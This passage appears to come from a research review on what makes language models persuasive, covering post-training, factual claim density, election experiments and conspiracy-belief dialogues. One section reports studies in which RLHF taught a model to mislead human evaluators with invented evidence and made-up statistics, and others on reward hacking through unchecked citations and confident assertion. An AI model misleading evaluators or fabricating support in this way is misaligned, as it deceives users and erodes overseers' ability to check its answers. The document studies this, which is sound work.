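| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own versions | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| Alibaba's post-training of Qwen1.5-72B in place of the team's | 2.4 pp | about 0.8 to 4.0 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.15 pp | 2.32 to 3.99 |
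| Reward model chooses replies, open models | 2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | 0.26 pp | −0.17 to 0.69 |

Later training can therefore increase persuasiveness as much as a tenfold increase in compute does, or more, and it costs far less. But "post-training" covers very different procedures, and one in the table had no clear effect.

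### A study of successive training stages

In a study from October 2026, imitation worked and preference data did not, which seems at first to contradict these results. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, to stop it from refusing to write persuasively. Next they fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from the Anthropic experiment that Carrasco-Farré had analysed. Finally, they used preference optimization to train it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

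To test the results, the team randomly assigned 835 US adults to read texts from one of the three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Each person read about ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their own position before and after each text. The team used a language model as a judge only during training, to help select the settings.

On the study's scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.103 after texts from the conspiracy-trained model and by 0.178 after texts from the model also trained on persuasive arguments, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization raised the average only to 0.185, a further 0.03 standard deviations. With about 175 people in each group, the uncertainty is roughly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so this last stage could have modestly increased or decreased persuasiveness.

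The two studies may disagree about imitation because their models had different training beforehand. The *Levers* models had trained on ordinary conversation before they imitated anything. The model in the newer study had just trained on conspiracy websites, and may have written poor arguments until it trained on better examples in the next stage. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test a version that skipped the conspiracy stage, so their result could reflect recovery from that stage as much as any new skill in persuasion.

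The preference data also differed. In the newer study, they came from the same small collection of arguments that the model had just imitated, so they could add little. The *Levers* reward model drew on tens of thousands of conversations and took into account what the person had written when scoring each reply.

There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than neutral texts did (0.055 against 0.056), although GPT-4 has persuaded people in many other experiments and in this one was told to persuade and given personal data about each reader. A follow-up analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral texts, by 0.127 for a person with a typical starting opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal averages. The team also did not preregister the study, which it acknowledges was an oversight.

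### Does human approval teach models to sound convincing?

If people approve of whatever sounds convincing, ordinary training on human preferences could make a model persuasive without anyone intending it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate but heavily hedged one, and that training on their choices pushes models to assert rather than hedge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly argues that citations make an answer look well supported, and that the usual training process skips the expensive step of checking them.

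In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 model questions about long stories, each with two possible answers, and had it argue for the answer it chose. They then trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model that imitated human preferences. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and access to the story to decide which answer was right.

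Training made evaluators approve the model's answers more often but hardly made the answers more accurate. Evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% of the time afterwards. A second reward model, built from the general preferences of chatbot users, produced a similar rise. In a separate test, acceptance of faulty computer programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, an evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing.

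*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training produces misleading persuaders. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it could not have recognised a right answer. The persuading model therefore had no way to learn to be right, and training could improve only how plausible its arguments sounded.

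Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return, so it seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They thought the problems they found in the programming test were unlikely to explain most of its effect.

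Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies shorten texts in training to save computing power. They also argue that real raters lack time to check long documents, so a reward model that doesn't see the story is a realistic stand-in for them.

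That defence makes the experiment relevant to cases where nobody can check the answers, but not to approval training in general. The flaw also helps explain why models persuade. The model lacked access to most of the facts during training, yet training still made its wrong arguments more convincing to people who had the story in front of them. Rewarding plausibility can therefore make a model more persuasive without giving it any new knowledge. Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on correctness, and it misled people far less often.

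It is unknown how much this contributes to the persuasiveness of commercial chatbots. Two comparisons suggest different answers. Alibaba's version of Qwen1.5-72B was more persuasive than the uniformly tuned version, and companies commonly use human preferences in post-training. But in the pilot for the 24-model experiment, a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained extensively on human preferences was no more persuasive than a lightly tuned version. In both comparisons, the versions differed in their entire post-training, so neither isolates the effect of human approval. Chandna and colleagues' test concerned the approval of paid raters, which they distinguish from feedback by a product's users. They regard training on user feedback as a demonstrated source of misleading behaviour in real products.

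### The missing test of pretraining text

The evidence is strongest for training on preference data that record actual changes of opinion, because the *Levers* reward model made open models clearly more persuasive when nothing else changed. Fine-tuning on examples of argument helped a conspiracy-trained model but had no reliable effect on models that could already hold an ordinary conversation.

The evidence about facts is only indirect, because none of these experiments varied the content of the pretraining text and then measured human opinion. The *Levers* models were trained on different amounts of text, but the team did not choose what was in it. In the study of successive stages, the researchers chose the texts but used them for fine-tuning, after Meta had already trained the model on trillions of tokens.

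A direct test would pretrain several models of the same size on equal amounts of text with different contents. One model's text could leave out political argument, for example, and another's could include it but leave out the statistics and policy facts that people cite. All the models would then get the same post-training and talk with randomly assigned people. If the model trained without political argument persuaded as well as an ordinary one, it would have learned persuasive technique from other kinds of writing or would not need it. If the model trained without policy facts persuaded much less, that would be good evidence that pretraining matters because it gives models things to say.

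Such a test would be expensive because each version needs its own pretraining, and very small models persuade too little to be useful. The Qwen model with half a billion parameters moved opinion by only about 1 pp, so there is almost no effect that a change in training text could reduce. At 7 billion parameters the effect was above 5 pp, enough for a large experiment to detect a substantial reduction.

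## Factual claims: what separated the more persuasive conversations

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. If models persuade mainly by supplying facts, they should be more persuasive when told to argue from evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to values, and conversations with more facts should shift opinion further. The results broadly support both predictions, but they don't show whether the facts themselves changed people's minds.

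### Eight sets of instructions

Six of the eight randomly assigned sets of instructions each described a single persuasion strategy. The seventh described all six strategies and let the model mix them, and the eighth, the basic prompt, told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

| Instructions | What the model was to do | Effect relative to the basic prompt | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
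|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the six strategies | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people support the position | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
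| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's own values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then offer reasons | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

Models moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points with the information prompt, 27% more than the 8.34 points with the basic prompt. Both figures are averages over all three experiments, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.45 points.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two well-known campaign techniques, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a position as serving values the listener already holds, for example by describing a lower speed limit as a duty to one's neighbours. In deep canvassing, which comes from door-to-door campaigning, the canvasser asks open questions to draw out a voter's views before making any argument. In the first experiment, participants sent about one more message per conversation under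 deep canvassing than under the information prompt, so its weaker result was not due to people leaving early.

These techniques may still work well for human campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see an AI as less empathic than a person, which would make strategies that depend on empathy less effective. They also had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to see whether the models had followed their instructions. The assigned strategy scored highest under each prompt, but nobody checked the grades against human judgment.

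### Counting the claims

The team measured claim density, the number of factual claims in a conversation, by having GPT-4o list every checkable statement in the persuading model's messages, leaving out anything obvious or very widely known. "Thirty people died on this road last year" would count, even if it was false, but "speeding can be dangerous" would not. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations, or about five in each.

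Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages. Their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear match. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.93 with one fact-checker's and 0.69 with the other's, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated at 0.78 with each other. GPT-4o's counts were therefore about as consistent with the fact-checkers' counts as those were with each other.

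For this check, the team chose messages with evenly spread numbers of claims, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the totals agree, because a counter that always found twice as many claims as a person would still correlate perfectly with that person's counts.

### What an extra claim was worth

The team averaged the number of claims and people's final opinions for each set of instructions. They did this separately for four rounds of conversations, two of them in the first experiment, which produced 32 pairs of averages. Across these pairs, each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 pp of persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38:

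predicted difference in effect = 0.30 × difference in number of claims.

At 0.30 pp per claim, a strategy that produces 15 more claims than another should be about 4.5 pp more persuasive. The interval for the slope gives a range of about 3.5 to 5.7 pp.

Individual comparisons can differ widely from this average. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. The formula predicts a gain of 5.2 pp, but the actual gain was 2.8 pp. The social norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt, yet was 0.9 pp less persuasive in that experiment. The kind of claim probably matters as well as the number. The social norms prompt called for endorsements and statistics about local support, which show who agrees with a policy but not whether it would work.

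Models also differed in how much more persuasive their claims made them. These figures, again from the third experiment, include conversations in which a reward model chose the replies.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Claims, information prompt | Effect, other prompts | Effect, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 pp | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 27.8 | 11.8 pp | 15.4 pp |
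| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 pp | 15.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 9.0 pp | 11.8 pp |

The information prompt increased both the number of factual claims and persuasion in every model. But under that prompt, Grok-3 made 13 more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 and was 3.7 percentage points less persuasive.

The table also suggests that OpenAI's later training made GPT-4o more persuasive largely by leading it to supply more facts. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version made 17 more claims than the August 2024 version and was 5.0 pp more persuasive, almost exactly what the slope predicts. Under the other prompts, it was 3.3 pp more persuasive, but its extra claims would predict only 1.9 pp, so it may also have improved in some way that the number of claims doesn't measure.

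Claims explain much less of the reward model's effect in the open Llama models. The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those would account for about 0.35 pp, so most of the effect must have come from something else about the replies it selected.

### How much of the variation follows the count

Hackenburg and colleagues also analyzed every condition in their experiments, not just the eight strategies. Each condition was a combination of model, training, instructions and personalization. They estimated that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

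To get this figure, they first used a machine-learning method to predict the average number of claims in each condition. They then compared three ways of predicting people's final opinions. The baseline used initial opinions and the experiment each person took part in. The second added the predicted number of claims, and the third also added a direct prediction of how persuasive each condition would be. If R² is the share of variation in final opinions that a method captures, the comparison amounts to

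share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) / (R² of third method − R² of baseline).

If the three values are 0.700, 0.711 and 0.725, the third method improves on the baseline by 0.025, and claims alone account for 0.011 of that, or 44%.

The 44% figure therefore describes differences between conditions. It does not mean that facts produced 44% of the average opinion change, and it does not explain why one person changed their opinion more than another in the same condition. Among models post-trained by their developers, the figure was 75%. These models all wrote competently, so the amount of information they supplied may have been one of the main remaining differences between them. The open models included some very weak ones, which could fail to persuade for other reasons.

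The link is less certain when comparing strategies rather than individual conversations. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. In an earlier preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so under the published interval, claim density could account for anywhere from about 1% to 98% of the variation in how well the strategies persuade.

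The interval is wide because there were only eight strategies. The interval around the slope is much narrower, but its calculation apparently treats the 32 averages as independent, even though the same eight strategies recur in each round, so it is probably too narrow.

After each conversation, participants also rated how much they felt they had learned. Across the strategies, these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (interval 0.55 to 1.00), a stronger result than the first measure gave. The ratings do not depend on GPT-4o's counting, but they have their own weakness, because people who have just changed their minds may conclude they learned something.

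### Why the number of claims may not be the cause

The team assigned the instructions at random but left the number of claims to each model. The information prompt's advantage is therefore sound causal evidence about the instructions, but it doesn't establish that making more claims caused the advantage, because the instructions also changed other things.

In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, described the successful instruction as telling models to pack their arguments with "as many facts as possible". The actual prompt, which did not specify a quantity, told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, concentrate on things the user was unlikely to know, explain complex points simply, use analogies and answer common misconceptions. Any of these instructions could have helped persuade users.

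Length is another possible cause, since stating more facts takes more words. If each claim added 20 words to a conversation, and every 20 extra words added 0.30 pp of persuasion regardless of content, the data would show a gain of 0.30 pp per claim even if the facts themselves had no effect. Relevance could also explain the gain, because a model looking for evidence about a policy may stay closer to the issue than one telling a story. Or the facts might make the model seem like an expert, and people might defer to it without considering what it told them.

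The 2026 trials against human persuaders provide some evidence against length as the explanation for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in their persuasive effects. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone. When the team analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But the team did not randomly assign the number of claims in these trials either, so groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

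Even if making more claims does cause greater persuasion, it could do so in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little persuasion, or that more claims might make it more likely that one suits the listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case the content of each would matter less. The team cannot tell from its data which of these explanations apply.

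The 2026 analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling has the same predicted effect, whether from 5 claims to 10 or from 20 to 40. This is a reason not to apply the 0.30 pp slope to very large numbers of claims, which newer models may produce more often. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an average of 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 in *Levers*, but the *Levers* figure averages over many models and strategies, so the model's age may not explain the whole difference.

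### Keeping facts out of conversations with voters

Removing the facts is a more direct test. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues included this test in their experiments around national elections, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025).

The first experiment, in late 2024, involved more than 2,300 Americans. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with a model randomly assigned to support one of the two. Each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the model had instructions to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants then rated the candidates again. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris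 model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

The team repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 people in Canada in the week before the April 2025 election and more than 2,100 in Poland in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential vote. The models in Canada supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and those in Poland supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Effects in both countries were nearly three times as large as in the United States.

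When the researchers prevented the models from citing facts and data, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. If the usual Polish effect was about 9 points (three times the middle of the American range), a 78% reduction would leave about 2 points.

Lin and colleagues also classified the models' arguments into 27 strategies. Supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. These results are correlational, like the claim counts in *Levers*. The comparison with models that couldn't use facts is better evidence, because the researchers imposed that restriction deliberately. It also extends the finding from policy opinions to candidate preferences,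 in two other countries. The setting was still artificial, since participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia pointed out.

Removing facts eliminated most of the persuasive effect in Poland. This is hard to reconcile with *Levers*, where the figures imply that most of the effect would remain. Deep canvassing there produced only one or two claims per conversation but moved opinion by about 6.8 pp, nearly two thirds of the effect of the information prompt. If the 0.30 pp slope holds down to zero claims, the basic prompt would still move opinion by about 7.5 pp without any factual claims.

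Part of the explanation may be that a model forbidden to use facts differs from one that happens to use few. A deep-canvassing model could still give reasons, and it could cite a fact when a user's objection called for one. A model barred from using facts has to leave that objection unanswered or reply in generalities. The ban may also make replies shorter. In a similar comparison about conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026), the model without facts wrote about a third fewer words than the ordinary version, though its instructions also ruled out reasoning. The reductions in Canada and Poland are therefore strong evidence that fact-based argument matters, but they may overstate how much of the effect comes from the facts alone.

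## Conspiracy beliefs: removing one ingredient at a time

The effect of banning facts is easier to interpret when researchers also remove other ingredients from the same conversation and compare how much persuasive effect is lost. Three researchers have done this with conversations in which a model tries to weaken a person's existing belief in a conspiracy theory.

### The 2024 study and its correction

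*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conspiracy beliefs persist because believers have rarely met counterevidence that is strong enough and specific enough to their own reasons. Many psychologists have instead assumed that argument does little against conspiracy theories, because the theories satisfy psychological needs and believers distrust official sources. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what made it convincing. Some then talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while a control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. The conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average. The reduction was still there two months later, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell as well.

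The published analysis contained errors. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern to warn readers of unresolved problems. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published code did not screen participants as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers found these problems after learning that others could not easily reproduce some of their numbers. They told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice.

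The team posted corrected data in September 2026 in its public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

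### Seven variations on one conversation

The same three researchers then tried to find out why the conversations worked, and reported the results in *Just the Facts* in November 2026. One possible reason was the evidence the model gave. People might also defer to a machine that seems neutral, lower their guard in a friendly conversation, or get worn down by long replies. The fall in belief might even come from the way the study measured it.

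The first experiment included 1,290 US adults. Each described a conspiracy theory and then explained what had convinced them. GPT-4 condensed the two answers into a one-sentence statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, they rated the same statement again. The analysis covers only people who had named a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. Their initial ratings averaged 82.

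In the baseline condition, the model received the statement, the person's rating and reasons, and instructions to persuade them to stop believing it. For example, if someone wrote that the flag on the Moon seemed to wave, the model could reply that a horizontal rod along the top edge held it out. Each of the other seven conditions changed one feature of this procedure.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
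|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 points | |
| Inform only | The model aimed to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 points | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | The model wrote as briefly as it could while still persuading | 13.8 points | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Declared aim | Participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
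| Debate | The instructions presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| General statement | The statement that participants rated left out the evidence they had cited | 13.3 points | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Earlier rating | Participants gave their first rating before writing about their evidence | 10.3 points | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

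A plus sign means belief fell further than in the baseline. The differences are adjusted for people's starting beliefs, so they do not exactly equal the gaps between the averages.

Only the no-facts condition clearly differed from the baseline. People in the no-facts condition were also less likely to move from the "true" half of the scale to the "false" half (5.7%, compared with 16.5% in the baseline).

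Using a general statement and taking the first rating earlier both tested whether the way belief was measured explained the effect. The usual statement could include a participant's own evidence, so a person might lower their rating after conceding one detail while still believing in the plot. Writing at length about a belief just before rating it might have affected the first rating. Neither change made the effect noticeably smaller, so the fall in belief does not seem to depend on these features of the survey.

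The declared-aim and debate conditions tested whether people had to see the AI as impartial for it to persuade them. They are a weaker test than their names suggest, because the instructions in both still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants learned that the AI would argue against them, but they had no reason to think it was biased. The results suggest that the AI can persuade people without hiding its aim, but they don't show how much people's trust in AI contributes.

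### How much the unchanged results rule out

The six conditions that appeared to match the baseline could still have been moderately less persuasive. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. If friendliness or length had accounted for a quarter of the effect, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

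Each of the six conditions very probably kept at least half of the baseline effect, with an estimated probability of 97% or higher in every case. The declared-aim condition is the least certain, because its interval allows for a loss of 56%. On average, the six conditions reduced belief by 0.6 points more than the baseline, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. That average makes it unlikely that most of the changes seriously weakened the effect, but a gain in one condition could offset a loss in another.

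The researchers also removed features one at a time, so they would have missed features that can replace each other. For example, if people listen to evidence when the AI seems friendly or impartial, removing either trait alone would change nothing, but removing both would ruin the effect.

The loss in the no-facts condition is much larger, and probably larger than the table shows. The first experiment had no control group, so its figures include any change that would have happened anyway. In the second experiment, people who talked with an AI about an unrelated subject lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from both conditions leaves an effect of 9.5 points in the baseline and 2.4 points without facts, a reduction of about three quarters. The reduction in the Polish election experiment was similar, at 78%.

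The agreement is partly luck, because the conspiracy estimate is imprecise. The interval for the no-facts condition is consistent with losing anywhere from about a quarter of the baseline effect to all of it.

### What the model did without evidence

The instructions in the no-facts condition ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. The model still had to clearly call the theory false, and it did so before using stories, analogies and appeals to feeling.

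The researchers had GPT-4o rate how the model argued in its first message to each person. In 91% of the no-facts conversations, compared with 54% of the baseline ones, that message encouraged empathy, typically by asking the person to think about those the events had affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. The model cited credible sources in 2% of the no-facts messages and 80% of the baseline ones, and appealed to expert agreement in 3% and 63%. In a separate count, the no-facts conversations averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims each, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

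This result bears on fluency and context tracking as well as on facts. The no-facts model was the same GPT-4, and it had the person's theory, rating and reasons and the same three rounds in which to respond. Its instructions called for the same simple language as the baseline instructions, and nothing in them made its prose less fluent. Without arguments, it achieved about a quarter of the effect. The ban also limited how the model could use its information about the person, since it could acknowledge their reasons but not answer them. Following a conversation may help mainly by letting a model choose which evidence to present.

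The "no facts" condition removed more than facts. If someone believes that NASA faked the moon landings, a model could reply that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for more than 50 years. The instructions ruled out that argument too, although it depends more on inference than on any obscure fact. They also removed sources and detail, and the replies became shorter. The condition is therefore evidence that factual argument as a whole matters, but it cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning that connects them to the theory.

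Separating the two may matter more for newer models. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, logical inferences made up 16% of the distinct claims, compared with 4% for GPT-4. Specific empirical claims fell from 47% to 37%.

With evidence banned, the model used stories and appeals instead. Some people may resent an AI that calls their belief false, gives no reason and asks them to think of grieving families. If so, the stories and appeals caused part of the lost effect. A model that simply stated its disagreement and then listened might have done better or worse, but the experiment did not test this.

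### Which strategies went with larger changes

GPT-4o rated messages for 16 strategies, which the team combined into five groups that tended to appear together. The team then estimated how much further belief fell when a first message scored one standard deviation higher on a group, holding the condition and the other four groups constant.

| Group of strategies | Examples | Extra fall in belief (95% interval) |
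|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Contradicting evidence, other explanations, logical flaws | 4.9 points (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Sources and experts | Credible sources, expert agreement | 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.2) |
| Rapport | Showing respect, finding common ground | −0.1 points (−2.2 to 1.9) |
| Harms and empathy | Harm done by the belief, effects on other people | −0.8 points (−2.6 to 0.9) |
| Stories and analogies | Anecdotes, metaphors, examples | −1.1 points (−2.9 to 0.8) |

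Evidence and sources were associated with larger falls in belief, while the other three groups had no clear relationship with the size of the fall. These are correlations, and some theories are easier to rebut than others. A person whose theory contains an obvious factual error may receive more evidence and also change their mind more readily.

The estimated strength of the relationship is also doubtful, more so than its direction. When the team used these estimates to explain the no-facts result, the missing facts and evidence alone accounted for an 11-point loss in the model. That is more than the actual loss of 7 points, and more even than the entire fall in belief in the baseline.

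The random assignment provides better evidence about rapport. The inform-only and short-reply models showed 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations less rapport than the baseline model, but neither was detectably less effective. The no-facts model showed as much rapport as the baseline but lost most of the effect. A warm manner was therefore neither necessary for a large effect nor enough to produce one. This fits the poor performance of deep canvassing in the *Levers* experiments.

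After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to explain their reactions in a sentence or two. Among the 584 people whose belief had fallen and who gave a usable answer, the most common explanation by far was that the AI had offered facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The 474 whose belief had stayed the same or risen complained of shallow answers and too little evidence, and some thought the AI was biased. These explanations are consistent with the other results but add little support, because people often don't know what changed their minds, and good evidence is a more flattering reason than a friendly tone.

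If evidence is what persuades people, those who care more about evidence should respond more. The team tested this with data from the 2024 study, in which some participants had completed a questionnaire about their willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The effect of the conversations was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in questionnaire score. However, participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some of them to describe themselves as open-minded. The statistical evidence was also borderline.

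### One message in place of a conversation

The second experiment tested whether back-and-forth conversation was necessary. The team randomly assigned 903 people to a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2, a single message from the same model, or a conversation about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. The single message responded to the reasons the person had given.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The share of the conversation's effect that a single message achieved is therefore

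(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) ≈ 79%.

The interval runs from 58% to 101%. The team estimated a 97% chance that the full conversation was better, but only a 7% chance that it was better by more than 5 points.

More people dropped out of the full conversation (5.1%) than out of the single-message group (0.8%), which could have made the conversation look more effective if the people it failed to persuade left. When the team assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, the conversation's effect was 12.5 points and the single message's effect was 10.3 points, or 82% as large.

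Participants were fairly committed to their theories, with an average starting belief of 81 out of 100. Even among those who considered their theory very or extremely important to how they saw the world, the full conversation reduced belief by 9.8 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else. But the study cannot represent the most committed believers if they avoid online surveys, and its participants were more educated and less religious than Americans in general.

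Limiting the model to a single message removed only part of its context tracking. The model could not answer objections, but it still had its most specific information, the person's own explanation of why they believed the theory. Using a generic article against the same theory would have removed that too, but neither experiment tested one. The result shows that one reply tailored to the person's reasons can produce most of the effect, but not how much less effective an untailored reply would be.

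### Relevant evidence or more evidence

The *Levers* experiments suggested that a model becomes more persuasive as it makes more factual claims. The short replies offer a test of this idea, because the researchers deliberately shortened them. They averaged 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the baseline, and 17.7 claims compared with 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the policy conversations, the shorter version should have lost

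0.30 × (26.2 − 17.7) ≈ 2.6 points.

Instead, belief fell by 2.7 points more than in the baseline. The interval runs from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, so it excludes a loss of persuasive effect as large as the one predicted.

The no-facts condition reduced both the number of claims and their relevance, so it cannot separate their effects. The 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation were about a tenth of all claims, so a typical conversation contained roughly seven claims, 19 fewer than in the baseline. At 0.30 points per claim, 19 fewer claims would account for a loss of 5.7 points, well within the interval around the actual loss of 7.2.

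In the short replies, by contrast, the number of claims fell by a third, but the share that were specific empirical claims hardly changed, at 45% compared with 48% in the baseline. The model's use of facts and evidence fell only slightly, by about a third of a standard deviation, and most of what it cut was reassurance and other social material. Its task was still to persuade, so it may have kept the claims that best answered the person and dropped the rest. If so, a reply works by addressing what convinced the person in the first place, and further facts add little after that.

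This comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, even though both used a scale from 0 to 100. The 0.30 figure comes from opinions about policy, where a new fact is one consideration among many and people can accept it without changing their view. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so a single fact can sometimes undermine it.

The counts may not be comparable either. In *Levers*, GPT-4o counted the claims and left out obvious or widely known statements. In this study, GPT-4.1 counted them and left out opinions, advice and general rhetoric. Nearly a quarter of the claims it found had little bearing on whether the theory was true, such as the claim that the same hospital had received both Kennedy and Oswald. If this method finds twice as many claims as the *Levers* method in the same text, the short replies lost only about four claims by the *Levers*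 standard. The predicted loss would be 1.3 points, which the interval does not exclude.

Diminishing returns would also weaken the test. In the third *Levers* experiment, switching from the basic prompt to the information prompt more than quadrupled the number of claims and added 2.8 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The short replies had 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, a difference of a little over half a doubling, so at that rate they should have lost about 0.7 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed gain per claim, but it is compatible with a gain that shrinks as claims accumulate.

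Shorter replies may also have made up for some of the lost evidence, because people may read them more carefully. The same instruction changed both length and evidence, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The evidence that relevance matters is also indirect, because the researchers never varied relevance by itself. For example, no condition gave people 26 accurate facts about the moon landings that didn't address their particular doubts. *Just the Facts* recommends experiments that separately vary how much evidence a model gives, how specific that evidence is and how closely it fits the person.

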